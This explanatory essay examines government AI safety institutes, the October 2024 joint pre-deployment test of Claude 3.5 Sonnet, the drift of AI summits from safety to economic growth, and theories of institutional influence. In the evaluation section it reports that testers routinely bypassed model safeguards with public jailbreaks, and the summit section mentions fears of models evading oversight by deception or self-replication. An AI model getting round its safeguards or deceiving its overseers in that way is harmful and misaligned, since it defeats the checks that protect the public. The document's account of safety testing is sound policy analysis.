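# Can government AI safety institutes keep their influence as international summits turn to economic opportunity?

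## What are AI safety institutes, and why were they created?

An AI safety institute is a government-backed technical body that tests advanced AI models, researches their risks and advises government about them. Britain and the United States founded the first two in November 2023, and about ten governments now run one or something similar. The institutes work mainly on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Most institutes have no power to regulate, and they usually see a model before its release only because the developer has agreed.

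"AI safety institute" is still the general term for all these bodies, but their individual names can mislead. The British body (the UK institute) has been called the AI Security Institute since February 2025. The American one (the US centre) has changed its name twice and is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and standards.

### What worried governments in 2023

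A year after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, called the release "a Sputnik moment for humanity". She was writing in the foreword to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), which explained the new institute's purpose. Some of the harms the paper listed had already happened, such as chatbots encouraging harmful actions or giving biased advice. Others were forecasts of misuse, including help with cyberattacks and chemical weapons. The most disputed was that people could permanently lose control of advanced systems. The paper attributed that fear to "some experts" and acknowledged that not everyone believed in such risks.

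They were more confident that government was in no position to find out. Few private organisations tested the most advanced systems, most of that testing took place inside the companies that built them, and no outsider could verify the results. Oliver Ilott, then the UK institute's director, told a Stanford symposium in 2024 that the "core problem for governments is one of ignorance", according to Digital Watch's *Are AI safety institutes shaping the future of trustworthy AI?*

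The British paper gives several reasons for a government to employ its own testers when companies already test themselves, and some are stronger than others. Companies test under commercial pressure and follow no common standard of quality. That is a good argument for outside testers, but they could work for a university or a nonprofit. Secrecy is a stronger reason for government testers. To judge whether a model's answer would help someone build a weapon, a tester has to know what the would-be attacker is missing, and some of that knowledge is classified. Ministers concluded that only governments could run evaluations that touch on national security. They added that no government could write sensible rules for a technology it did not understand, and that an official body could pass safety information between companies that competition law and trade secrets keep from sharing it directly.

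### Bletchley Park and the first two institutes

The UK government convened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including China, and the European Union endorsed a non-binding text, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They singled out the risks of deliberate misuse and failures of human control, said they were most concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They also resolved to build up public-sector capacity for testing and research.

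On the second day, a smaller group met without China: ten countries, the EU and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's record of that session, says they agreed on the importance of working together to test the next generation of models before and after release. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, goes further and says seven leading laboratories committed to pre-deployment testing at the UK institute. The chair's record is softer. It doesn't specify when developers must hand over a model or what they must hand over, and it includes no penalty for declining.

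Britain's AI Safety Institute began as a taskforce on foundation models, which the government announced in April 2023. The government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turned it into the institute during the summit. The institute's first job was to have a process ready for evaluating the models that developers would release in 2024.

Vice President Kamala Harris announced the American counterpart in London on 1 November. According to the US Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), the institute would sit within NIST, help develop standards for testing and security, work on ways to authenticate AI-generated content, and provide test environments for researchers. At the time, CSIS contrasted the American institute's focus on implementing policy with the British institute's focus on frontier research.

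A minister set up the British institute through a policy paper, and a government department set up the American one to support an executive order that President Biden had signed that week. Because neither was created by law, both could be set up quickly, but a later minister or president could also revise them without asking the legislature.

The model spread fast. Japan opened an institute in February 2024, Singapore gave the role to its existing Digital Trust Centre, and the EU put a safety unit inside its new AI Office. At the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, the same ten countries and the EU signed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). They commended the creation of "public and/or government-backed institutions" that facilitate safety research, testing "and/or" guidance, and said they aimed to link them in a network and that their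 methods should be compatible. Under that description, an office that only wrote guidance would qualify, so a government could take part without a laboratory of machine-learning engineers. The countries that followed had only this loose description to meet, which helps explain why the institutions differ so much.

### What an institute does, and what it cannot do

The institutes' main activity is testing, but they also do research, write guidance that may become technical standards, and exchange findings with companies and other governments. The UK institute released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use, and studied safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting. In July 2024, the US centre drafted guidelines on how developers should manage the risk that people misuse their models, including how to set risk thresholds and prevent model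 theft. The UK institute also housed the secretariat for an international scientific report on AI risks, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

An institute usually cannot license a developer, fine it or block a release. British ministers wrote in the founding paper that their institute "is not a regulator", is not responsible for release decisions and does not certify any system as safe. Its evaluations have no pass mark. The EU AI Office is the exception among the early bodies, because it enforces the AI Act and can investigate developers and request corrective action.

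The fullest early comparison is *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* by Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024). They surveyed seven jurisdictions and identified the British, American and Japanese institutes as a "first wave" of technical government bodies that concentrated on the safety of advanced AI and had no regulatory powers. They saw the lack of powers as an advantage, because a small expert body that did not issue licences or collect fines could avoid heavy procedure and political fights, and companies would find it easier to work with.

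Much of this still describes the institutes, but several of the generalisations have expired.

- Araujo and colleagues found in 2024 that only the UK institute had published significant work on concrete evaluations. The US centre published a detailed one the following month.
- All the institutes in their survey belonged to high-income jurisdictions. Kenya has since become a member of the international network.
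- They placed the UK institute in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. On its government page the UK AISI (the institute's initials) now describes itself as part of the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government.
- An explicit focus on "safety" was one of their defining traits, and the British and American bodies have both since taken names that put it differently.

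Their claim that technical bodies could keep political friction low has held up least well. The US centre was first renamed within months of a change of president.

### One evaluation, from agreement to publication

In October 2024 the two founding institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model by the American developer Anthropic. US AISI, as the US centre was then called, published an account of the whole process in *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*.

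Under a voluntary access agreement, a developer lets an institute test a model without any legal duty to do so. The US centre signed such agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. That summer, the UK institute tested an earlier version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and shared its results with the US centre.

Anthropic then gave both institutes access to the new model for a limited period before release. The version a developer supplies matters because a model that refuses dangerous requests may still have the knowledge to answer them, so a tester who receives only the finished product can wrongly conclude that it lacks that knowledge. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, made this complaint about the summer test. It argued that the UK institute had received only shallow access to a "near-final model", and that users with more time might later draw out abilities the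 testers had missed. The post inferred the shallow access from what Anthropic had not said, but its technical point is sound. Developers have since accepted part of it. The US centre's May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI allowed developers to supply models with safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026).

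The tests covered biology, cyber capabilities, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards. Each institute ran its own tests and compared the results with those of three other models, two of them OpenAI's. The institutes used four methods. In question answering, the model answered technical questions. Another model usually graded the answers, and a person who knew the correct ones checked. In agent tasks, testers gave the model software tools and a goal in a virtual environment and let it work until it succeeded or ran out of steps. Scientists also watched the model work and probed its limits, and red-teaming specialists, who deliberately attack a system to test it, tried to trick the model into answering malicious requests.

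| Test | Institute | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public cybersecurity challenges | US | 32.5% | 35% |
| "Apprentice"-level cybersecurity tasks | UK | 36% | 29% |
| Improving a machine-learning model (100% = best human improvement) | US | 57% | 48% |
| Software engineering tasks | UK | 66% | 64% |
| General reasoning tasks | UK | 47% | 35% |

Some of these gaps mean very little. On 40 challenges, the difference between 32.5% and 35% is a single challenge, and the institutes warned that small differences could fall within the margin of error. The absolute scores are now out of date. In its later *Frontier AI Trends Report*, UK AISI reported that models completed, on average, half of its apprentice-level cyber tasks, up from about a tenth in early 2024.

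The other two areas gave clearer results. In biology, Claude scored well below human experts on most of the American question sets, but it improved when the testers connected it to bioinformatics tools, and sometimes outperformed the experts. Testing the model without those tools would have understated what a user with ordinary scientific software could do. On safeguards, the US testers got past the model's protections in most cases using publicly available jailbreaks (inputs that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions). British testers reported that they could do so routinely.

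Both institutes sent their findings to Anthropic before the model went on sale on 22 October. Neither had the authority to delay the release, which was Anthropic's decision. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* records the joint test.

The institutes published their account on 19 November, four weeks after the release. They chose what went into it, and the UK institute withheld all its biology results. Publishing what a model can do with pathogens poses an obvious security risk, but withholding it prevents outsiders from checking the part of the work for which a government tester has the best claim to be indispensable. The founding paper had said only that the institute would share results "as appropriate", so officials can decide case by case what to publish. The institutes also called their findings preliminary because they had limited time and resources.

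### The early objections

Critics had raised doubts about the model well before that test. One concern was that the institutes might duplicate the work of the International Organization for Standardization and similar bodies, which already write technical standards. Araujo and colleagues acknowledged this risk, and that the institutes might blur responsibility for standards, but answered that the older organisations are slow and that the institutes could supply them with expertise. The overlap was modest for the two founding bodies, because the US centre sat inside a standards agency and Britain left standard-setting to a separate hub under the Alan Turing Institute. A stronger complaint was that a club of rich countries was bypassing the United Nations. China in particular wanted international cooperation on AI to run through the UN.

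Dependence on the companies was the more serious worry. In April 2024 Politico reported that developers were not giving the UK institute the access they had promised. The institute denied this, but it had no power to compel them in any case. Critics also feared that officials who rely on a company's goodwill would be lenient with it, and that a friendly voluntary arrangement would make governments less willing to pass binding rules. Araujo and colleagues recommended transparency and a clear separation from the regulators. This might protect an institute's reputation for impartiality, but it does little to secure access, since a developer that dislikes a published finding can decline the next test.

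The last objection was to how the institutes understood risk. Researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, argued in May 2024 that developers can game benchmarks and red teaming, that these tests provide little information about bias and fairness, and that examining a model in isolation reveals little about its effects where people use it. Other critics, especially in the United States, objected to any emphasis on safety because they believed it would make their country lose its lead over China. On paper, the UK institute addressed the Ada Lovelace researchers' concerns, because ministers had listed societal impacts such as biased outputs, psychological harm and damage to democracy among its four evaluation priorities. But the joint test of October 2024 covered none of these impacts.

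## How did the summits move from safety to economic opportunity?

At Bletchley Park, governments said they would keep cooperating through "future international AI Safety Summits". None of the three summits since then has kept that name. South Korea hosted the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, France the AI Action Summit in February 2025 and India the AI Impact Summit in February 2026. Each ended with a non-binding declaration. Warnings about advanced AI became more specific in Seoul, faded in Paris and disappeared in New Delhi.

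### What governments signed

| Summit | Endorsers | Stated aim | Risks of frontier models | The institutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Understand and manage the risks of frontier AI, and share its benefits | Misuse and loss of control, with possible "catastrophic" harm | Not named, but a promise of public-sector capacity for testing and research |
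| AI Seoul Summit, 2024 | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU; ministers of 27 countries and the EU | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | Chemical and biological weapons, deception, models that copy themselves | Support for creating, expanding and linking them |
| AI Action Summit, Paris, 2025 | 58 at the first count, including China but not the US or UK | Open, inclusive and ethical AI | Praise for the safety work of earlier summits, nothing new on frontier models | Not named |
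| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency | Spread the benefits of AI widely | None | Not named |

The Seoul summit produced a leaders' declaration and a longer statement by ministers, which Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources published together as *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The ministers were more specific about frontier risk than anyone had been at Bletchley. They were concerned about models that could help non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, or that could evade human oversight by deceiving people or replicating without permission. They accepted an increasing role in promoting "credible external evaluations" of the most dangerous models. They also planned for their institutes to share evaluation datasets and work together on testing guidelines, and every later summit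 declaration gave the institutes less to do.

But the agenda also widened at Seoul. The leaders called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals", and the ministers gave each its own section in their statement. They wanted more use of AI in manufacturing, logistics and finance, and better access for small firms and developing countries. China had endorsed the Bletchley text but did not sign either Seoul statement.

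The New Delhi declaration (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026) has seven themes, including skills, energy efficiency, scientific research and economic growth. In one short section on "secure and trusted AI", governments recognise the importance of industry-led voluntary measures, technical solutions and policies that "enable innovation". The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the declaration. The item closest to the institutes' work is a Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice. The declaration also welcomes an International Network of AI for Science Institutions, which has a similar name to the institutes' own network but is meant to speed up the use of AI in research.

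The table below shows the change through word counts for the Bletchley text, the Seoul leaders' declaration and the New Delhi text. The counts include headings, plurals and compounds such as "risk-based", but exclude "cybersecurity".

| Word | Bletchley | Seoul | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| Risk | 18 | 4 | 0 |
| Security | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Growth | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Innovation | 2 | 3 | 4 |

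The main change from the Bletchley text to the New Delhi one is that "safety" and "risk" fell from 30 mentions to none. The New Delhi text is somewhat shorter, but that can't explain the drop. "Growth" is no more common in it than in the Bletchley text, and "innovation" is only slightly more common.

Anda Bologa made the same observation for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a Washington think tank. She wrote that the New Delhi declaration does not use "risk" or "safety", and she is right. It does not use "safe" either. She does misquote the line on security, as "potential security aspects remain important". Governments called "deepening our understanding" of those aspects important. The same phrase is in the UK government's text of the Bletchley Declaration from 27 months earlier, where the signatories called deepening their understanding of AI's potential risks "especially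 urgent". Whether or not the Indian drafters were adapting that sentence, their text has "security aspects" in place of "risks" and "important" in place of "especially urgent".

Last-minute bargaining at the summit did not remove the warnings either. On 10 February, more than a week before the leaders met, officials in Brussels circulated a revised draft, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026). Its wording is almost identical to the final text. India delayed publication by a day, but its government said this was to get as many signatures as possible, according to an AFP report in Free Malaysia Today (2026).

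### Paris, February 2025

The Paris summit opened three weeks after Donald Trump returned to the White House, and investment dominated it. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of largely private investment in French AI. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, launched InvestAI, a plan to mobilise €200 billion across the EU, including €20 billion for very large computing centres. Bologa describes the summit as a contest over who could fund computing power and get AI into industry. The Europeans made their pledges after the backers of Stargate, an American project that aims to spend $500 billion on data centres, had announced it at the White House on 21 January, although Bologa places the project after Paris.

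Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He said the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". He argued that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and warned other governments against working with authoritarian states, clearly meaning China. He also said that when a dominant company asks for safety regulation, governments should consider whether the rules would protect the public or the company. That is a reasonable question about any licensing scheme, since compliance costs fall hardest on small firms, but it is a weaker objection to an institute that cannot license anyone. Vance said safety concerns would not disappear altogether, but he did not indicate who should deal with them.

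The Paris declaration called for AI that was "open", "inclusive" and "ethical", and for a global dialogue on governance. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) counted 58 signatories, including China and the summit's co-organiser, India. The signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on safety and noted companies' voluntary commitments, but did not extend either.

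The United States and Britain refused to sign. Their reasons differed, though Bologa gives them together. Vance feared slowing innovation, while Downing Street's spokesman said the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not properly address the harder questions about national security. Critics suspected that Britain was just following Washington, which Downing Street denied. Britain's stated reason does fit what ministers did within days, when they put "security" into the UK institute's name.

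At Seoul, ministers had planned to work with companies and researchers to define the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and they hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. Neither the Paris declaration nor the New Delhi one contained any thresholds. The final version of Yoshua Bengio's scientific report, which the ministers had also looked forward to, did appear in January 2025.

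### What moved the agenda

The summits began to move away from safety at least eight months before Trump took office, so the change of American president can't explain why the shift began. In May 2024 the leaders at Seoul were already looking forward to "the upcoming AI Action Summit to be held in France", in a text that the Biden administration signed. France had therefore already dropped "safety" from the title.

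The host governments did more to cause the shift. A host chooses the summit's title and themes and leads the drafting, and it wants something to show voters. A promise of investment serves that purpose better than a paragraph about loss of control. France had Mistral, one of Europe's few developers of frontier models, to promote. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said his country had secured more than $250 billion in infrastructure commitments at its summit, according to NewsX (2026), while Fortune (2026) put $200 billion in its headline. Neither figure is money spent, and a host has an incentive to count generously. Switzerland, the next host, similarly wants to present itself as a "dynamic research and innovation hub", according to Switzerland Global Enterprise's *Switzerland plans AI summit in Geneva in 2027* (2025).

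Developing countries had their own reasons to want a different agenda. A country whose researchers and firms cannot afford computing power is unlikely to make testing a few American and Chinese models its first concern. The Bletchley signatories had acknowledged the digital divide, but it became a central subject in New Delhi, where governments stressed that AI resources should be affordable and accessible. Fortune reported that many participants hoped the summit would help "middle powers" shape the technology, so that most of the benefits did not stay with a handful of companies in two countries.

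That wish cannot explain the similar shift in the G7, a group of seven rich democracies. In 2023, the G7 wrote a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI through its Hiroshima Process, and the leaders at the Seoul summit still wanted to put it into practice a year later. But when the G7 leaders met at Kananaskis, Canada, in June 2025, they issued a statement on *AI for Prosperity*, which was mainly about getting governments and small businesses to adopt AI and about meeting its demand for energy. No developing country was a party to that statement. Competition for growth among the rich countries and the new American position explain it better.

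The American position had the most influence on what a summit could agree on. The United States rejected the Paris text and a year later signed the New Delhi one, which relies on voluntary measures led by industry. Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the large technology companies, told AFP that the American signature showed the agenda was "AI-industry approved". Her conclusion is too strong for the declaration as a whole, which dozens of governments signed for their own reasons, but it is more convincing as an explanation of what the declaration leaves out. After the United States showed in Paris that it was willing to stay out, any host that wanted its signature had a strong reason to drop anything the Americans disliked.

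### What the companies promised

Companies made their most demanding summit promises at Seoul. Sixteen developers from North America, Europe, Asia and the Gulf signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. They promised to assess the severe risks of their frontier models, define thresholds beyond which those risks would be intolerable, and explain how they would keep each model below its thresholds. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep it below them. Before the Paris summit, each company was to publish a safety framework that set all this out.

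The commitments left the important judgements to the companies, which set their own thresholds and decided whether their models had crossed them. Signatories agreed to consider the results of outside evaluations, including those by their home governments, "as appropriate". They also promised to explain how, "if at all", outsiders were involved in assessing risk. A company could therefore comply by stating that no institute had tested its model.

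The commitments made no institute or government responsible for checking compliance, and they set no penalty for a company that missed the deadline. Outsiders such as METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, did some of the checking. In 2025, METR counted twelve companies with published safety frameworks, out of the twenty that had signed by then. Few developers had published such a framework before Seoul, so this was a real effect for a voluntary promise. But the count shows only that the companies wrote the documents. Checking whether a company applied its thresholds honestly would require access to its internal tests, and the commitments gave nobody a right to see them.

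The company promises in New Delhi had a different purpose. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026) reported two voluntary New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Under the first, developers would provide evidence about how people use AI, which could help governments plan for changes in jobs and skills. The second was about evaluating models in more languages and local settings. Both would be useful, and the second would correct a weakness, since developers have done much of their testing in English. But neither commits developers to looking for dangerous capabilities or holding back models that have them. The evidence on use would also come from the companies' own records, which governments have little means of verifying.

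### Was the shift a loss?

The argument that this shift was a loss is mainly about testing. Bologa argues that the New Delhi declaration's playbooks and guiding principles set no firm expectations about testing, disclosure or liability, while companies are deploying AI very fast. Kak called the declaration "another round of generic voluntary promises".

The Bletchley Declaration didn't bind companies either, but the governments there said that developers of unusually powerful systems had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing. An institute that wanted access to a model could cite a text that both its own government and the developer's had endorsed. The New Delhi declaration doesn't give institutes similar support for requesting access.

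How much such a text ever helped the institutes is hard to say. They got their access through direct agreements with developers, and those agreements continued after the language was gone. The US centre signed new ones in May 2026, three months after New Delhi. So losing the language did not stop frontier testing, at least in the US, where most of the leading developers are. An international text was probably more useful to newer institutes without such agreements, because they have less to offer developers and are less likely to get a meeting.

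Defenders of the shift can point to the number of countries that signed. Early counts for New Delhi ranged from 88 to 91, partly because outlets counted different things and governments may have joined late. The Indian ministry's list has 92 entries: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. It includes Bolivia, Ethiopia and Nepal, none of which attended the Bletchley summit. Their presence partly answers the old complaint that a club of rich countries was making the rules. A forum with 90 member countries could also reach a stronger agreement later, and more governments would then feel bound by it.

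The United States and China had both already endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of catastrophic harm, so having both sign in New Delhi is a smaller gain than it seems. Of the 28 countries at Bletchley, all but Nigeria and Türkiye signed in New Delhi. India did bring back the United States and Britain after Paris, and it added more than sixty countries. In exchange, governments that had described the dangers of AI together at Bletchley signed a text that left those dangers out. They include every government with a founding member in the institutes' international network.

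The harm to the institutes was mainly political. At Seoul, ministers from 27 countries affirmed the institutes' "unique role" in international cooperation on AI risk, a statement officials could cite when defending their budgets. The next two declarations contained no newer endorsement.

### Geneva, June 2027

Switzerland will hold the fifth summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, with the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) sets out two priorities, which are to use AI as a driver of "prosperity and progress for all" and to foster its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use".

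So the word "safe" has returned, but in a limited sense. Safe *use* could mean that a hospital checks a diagnostic tool or a school protects its pupils' data, whereas the institutes mostly examine what a model can do before anyone uses it. Human rights, a focus of an earlier Swiss plan from 2025, are not one of the two stated priorities either.

The Swiss Federal Council appointed Fabiola Gianotti to shape the strategy and content of the 2027 Geneva summit (*Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027*, 2026). She led CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, from 2016 to 2025, so she knows how governments can share a scientific institution over decades. The council expects the main event to cost about 6 million Swiss francs and has ruled that sponsors will have no influence over the agenda or political outcomes. The rule is sensible because some of the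 likely sponsors are companies that the summit would discuss.

Switzerland also aims to establish "stable and effective processes" for international dialogue, according to Albert Rösti, the federal councillor who announced the dates (NDTV, 2026). Such processes could matter more to the institutes than the summit's theme. Until now each host has been able to choose a new title and new priorities, which is how the Seoul ministers' thresholds could drop off the agenda without anyone formally rejecting them. A permanent process could keep such a task on the agenda from one summit to the next, but it could equally make the present emphasis on prosperity permanent.

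The published plan gives the institutes no role. It invites governments, international organisations, universities, companies and civil society, and it leaves the framework "sufficiently open" to take account of new developments. One came in November 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed a safety appeal by Macron that included a promise of shutdown mechanisms (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The Swiss are also holding consultations and events before June, called Road to Geneva, where governments and researchers can still propose subjects for the summit.

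## How can a body without legal powers have influence?

An institute that loses its mention in a summit declaration may still keep its staff, budget and access to models, but that doesn't settle whether it keeps its influence. An institute has influence, as the term is used here, when a company, government or international body acts differently than it would have without the institute's work.

Because the institutes have no power to compel companies, their influence depends on political backing and industry cooperation, according to *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control over AI. Araujo and colleagues argued that government status probably also helped the institutes negotiate access, because companies that refused risked stricter enforcement later. A credible threat of regulation therefore gives an institute some leverage, which it loses if ministers promise not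 to regulate.

### Four things that look like influence

Survival, funding, activity and access are easier to observe than influence, and easy to mistake for it. An institute could have all four and still make no difference. For example, a hypothetical institute in its fifth year has 200 staff and a budget that keeps up with inflation. Every large developer gives it new models three weeks before release, and it tests twelve models a year and publishes a careful report on each. But the developers have already fixed their release dates, and they do not change their safeguards. Ministers thank the institute and make the decisions they had planned to make. Other governments do not use its tests, and journalists quote the developers' own figures.

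An institute's findings can also understate its influence. A developer that expects a government test may fix a weakness beforehand, so the institute finds nothing even though the prospect of the test made the model safer.

Old and respected agencies also find it hard to measure their impact. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, adopted 1,436 investigative reports in 2025, 18% more than the year before, according to its *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. That figure measures activity, and the board's chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy, acknowledged in the same report that the board's full impact can be hard to quantify because it measures success by the injuries and deaths that do not happen. Auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, found that none of the goals in the board's strategic plan linked directly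 to its mission of making transport safer. They warned that without such goals, the board would struggle to connect its actions to the outcomes it wanted.

### Four routes to influence

A body that can only test, advise and publish has four main ways to change what others do.

| Route | Signs that it works | Signs that it fails |
|---|---|---|
| To developers | After a finding, the developer fixes a weakness or delays the release, and a second test confirms the change | The developer releases the same model on the same date, or quotes the test as reassurance |
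| To its own government | Officials change a plan, a budget or a rule after receiving the advice | Ministers cite the advice only for decisions they had already made |
| To other governments | Foreign institutes run the same tests, and the methods enter standards or rules abroad | Each country keeps its own methods, and meetings produce only statements |
| To the public agenda | Legislators, journalists and researchers cite the published evidence and ask for action | The debate relies on the developers' own figures |

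Suppose an institute discovers that a new model, due for release in two weeks, can find and exploit an unknown flaw in the control software that many water companies use.

Suppose an institute finds an attack that makes a model answer harmful requests, and tells the developer. The developer trains the model to refuse such requests and adds a filter to catch the rest. The institute tests again, and the attack fails. This counts as influence only if the developer did not already know about the problem. If its own testers had found it a month earlier and were working on the same fix, the institute only confirmed it. Dated records of who found what would show which of these happened. Anthropic received the findings of the October 2024 joint test before the release, but that timing alone does not show that the findings changed anything.

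The institute also warns the ministry responsible for water. Officials there get the software's maker to write a patch, then check that every water company installs it. This route to influence fails if the warning never leaves the department that runs the institute. It also fails, less visibly, if the minister uses the warning to defend a cybersecurity budget the cabinet had already approved.

A partner institute abroad then runs the same test on another developer's model and finds the same ability. Two years later, the test is part of an international standard. This is less likely if the test relies on classified details, because foreign testers cannot repeat a method they are not allowed to know.

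Finally, the institute publishes a summary without the technical details. A parliamentary committee questions the developer's chief executive about it and recommends, in a report, compulsory testing for models with this ability. The committee will do neither if the summary is so cautious that readers cannot tell what the institute found.

The routes can conflict. A developer shares an unreleased model partly because it trusts the institute to be discreet, but the institute has to publish to influence the public agenda. Security officials might want to keep the water flaw secret until every domestic water company has a patch, which would leave foreign ones exposed for longer. But publication can also increase the institute's influence over developers, since a company has more reason to fix a fault that its customers will read about.

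### Two theories of what happens when attention moves on

*Up and down with ecology* (Downs, 1972) describes a five-stage cycle of public attention. Its example is pollution, but Anthony Downs, an American economist, meant the argument to apply to most domestic problems. At first, only experts and a few interest groups are alarmed by a problem. Then a dramatic event makes the public anxious about it but confident that government can solve it. In the third stage, people realise that a solution would be expensive and would take away benefits that many of them enjoy. In the fourth, they feel discouraged, threatened or bored, and another issue takes over. After that, the problem gets less attention, with occasional revivals.

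Downs gave three conditions for a problem to go through this cycle: only a minority suffers from it directly, the arrangements that cause it benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and the problem is not, or is no longer, exciting in itself. AI risk easily meets the second condition, because users, investors and governments seeking growth gain from rapid deployment. It meets the first only in part, because few people have suffered serious harm from frontier models so far, but the catastrophes that governments described at Bletchley would not be confined to a minority. Whether it meets the third depends on events.

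Downs wrote that the institutions and programmes created while the public is alarmed about a problem "almost always persist", and often have some effect after public interest fades. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, founded for President Johnson's War on Poverty. It still existed when he wrote, and many of its programmes had done well, though with far less money than was needed to reduce poverty decisively. His theory predicts that the AI safety institutes will also survive, but with budgets too small for their task.

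Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, later tested Downs's idea on the whole US federal government. They coded 2,071 changes to federal organisations between 1933 and 1982 as foundations, abolitions or replacements of one body by another. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. In the five areas where they could compare, activity was on average 66% higher after the peak than before it, which supports Downs's claim that a problem never returns to its earlier obscurity. Replacements usually followed a wave of new bodies. In commerce, replacements rose from 38% of all changes in the 1930s to 76% in the 1940s. Subtracting the categories in the paper's tables gives about 970 replacements and about 310 outright abolitions over the whole period.

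This evidence is awkward for a minister's critics, because a government that wants less from a body seldom has to close it, and a reorganised or renamed body may be stronger or weaker than the old one. Peters and Hogwood counted organisational changes but did not measure influence, so we can't tell which from their numbers. They also warned that issues driven by wars and energy crises do not fade like those Downs described, because governments have to keep responding to the events.

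In *Introduction*, the opening essay of a special issue of *International Organization*, the political scientist Peter Haas (1992) argued that officials who face complex technical problems often cannot work out what their own country's interests are. They turn to what he called an epistemic community, a network of professionals with recognised expertise in the subject. Its members share values, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a practical policy goal. Members can explain cause and effect to officials, rule out options and help to define the national interest.

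Experts can influence policy only if officials are uncertain and the experts broadly agree. Officials often realise they are uncertain only after a crisis or shock. Haas noted that politics tends to decide the issue when the evidence is ambiguous and experts split into factions. Experts keep their influence longer if they hold posts inside ministries and international secretariats. Haas also acknowledged that officials sometimes ask for advice to justify a policy they have already chosen, to excuse waiting, or to share the blame if things go wrong.

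Haas distinguished epistemic communities from bureaucracies, which he thought largely work to preserve their missions and budgets. By that distinction, an AI safety institute is not itself an epistemic community, but is closer to the foothold that such a community needs in government. It is less certain that the institutes have a sufficiently united community behind them. Testers share many methods, but experts still disagree about the danger of losing control over AI.

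The two theories differ most clearly when the public has lost interest but officials are still uncertain. Downs's theory implies that the institutes would then survive on little money until something alarmed the public again. Haas's implies that they could become more influential if experts agreed. Haas would also expect them to lose influence if experts disagreed, even at the height of public concern.

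The evidence for Haas's theory also has a weakness. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, complained that most later research had looked narrowly at groups of scientists, one case at a time. These case studies, many of them chosen because experts mattered, cannot show how often governments ignore experts. That is a reason to check both theories against a body that failed as well as bodies that lasted.

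### The Office of Technology Assessment

The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 because its members faced the uncertainty Haas described. They had to judge technical programmes on the word of the officials who wanted to run them, and one representative complained that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by the executive branch's experts. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020), the office produced about 750 studies and papers, which set out options without recommending one. Its budget reached $21.3 million in the 1995 fiscal year, but Congress eliminated its funding that same year amid a wider effort to shrink government.

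Critics' main complaints were that the office was slow, duplicated other agencies' work and was biased. Its reports could take 18 months or more, and sometimes appeared after Congress had decided. Critics saw bias above all in its study of the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against ballistic missiles. Experts from the programme and from Los Alamos National Laboratory disputed the study's technical accuracy, while three reviewers chosen by the office's director commended it.

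Representative Ron Packard defended the cut on the grounds of duplication, admitting that the office had "done a good job" but saying that other congressional agencies could do the same work. Once the majority wanted savings, being replaceable was enough to doom the office despite its good work. The missile dispute also fits Haas's account, because it set experts against each other and opponents could afterwards dismiss the office as partisan. One party had also dominated Congress for most of the office's life, so when control changed in 1995, the new majority had less reason to see the office as its own.

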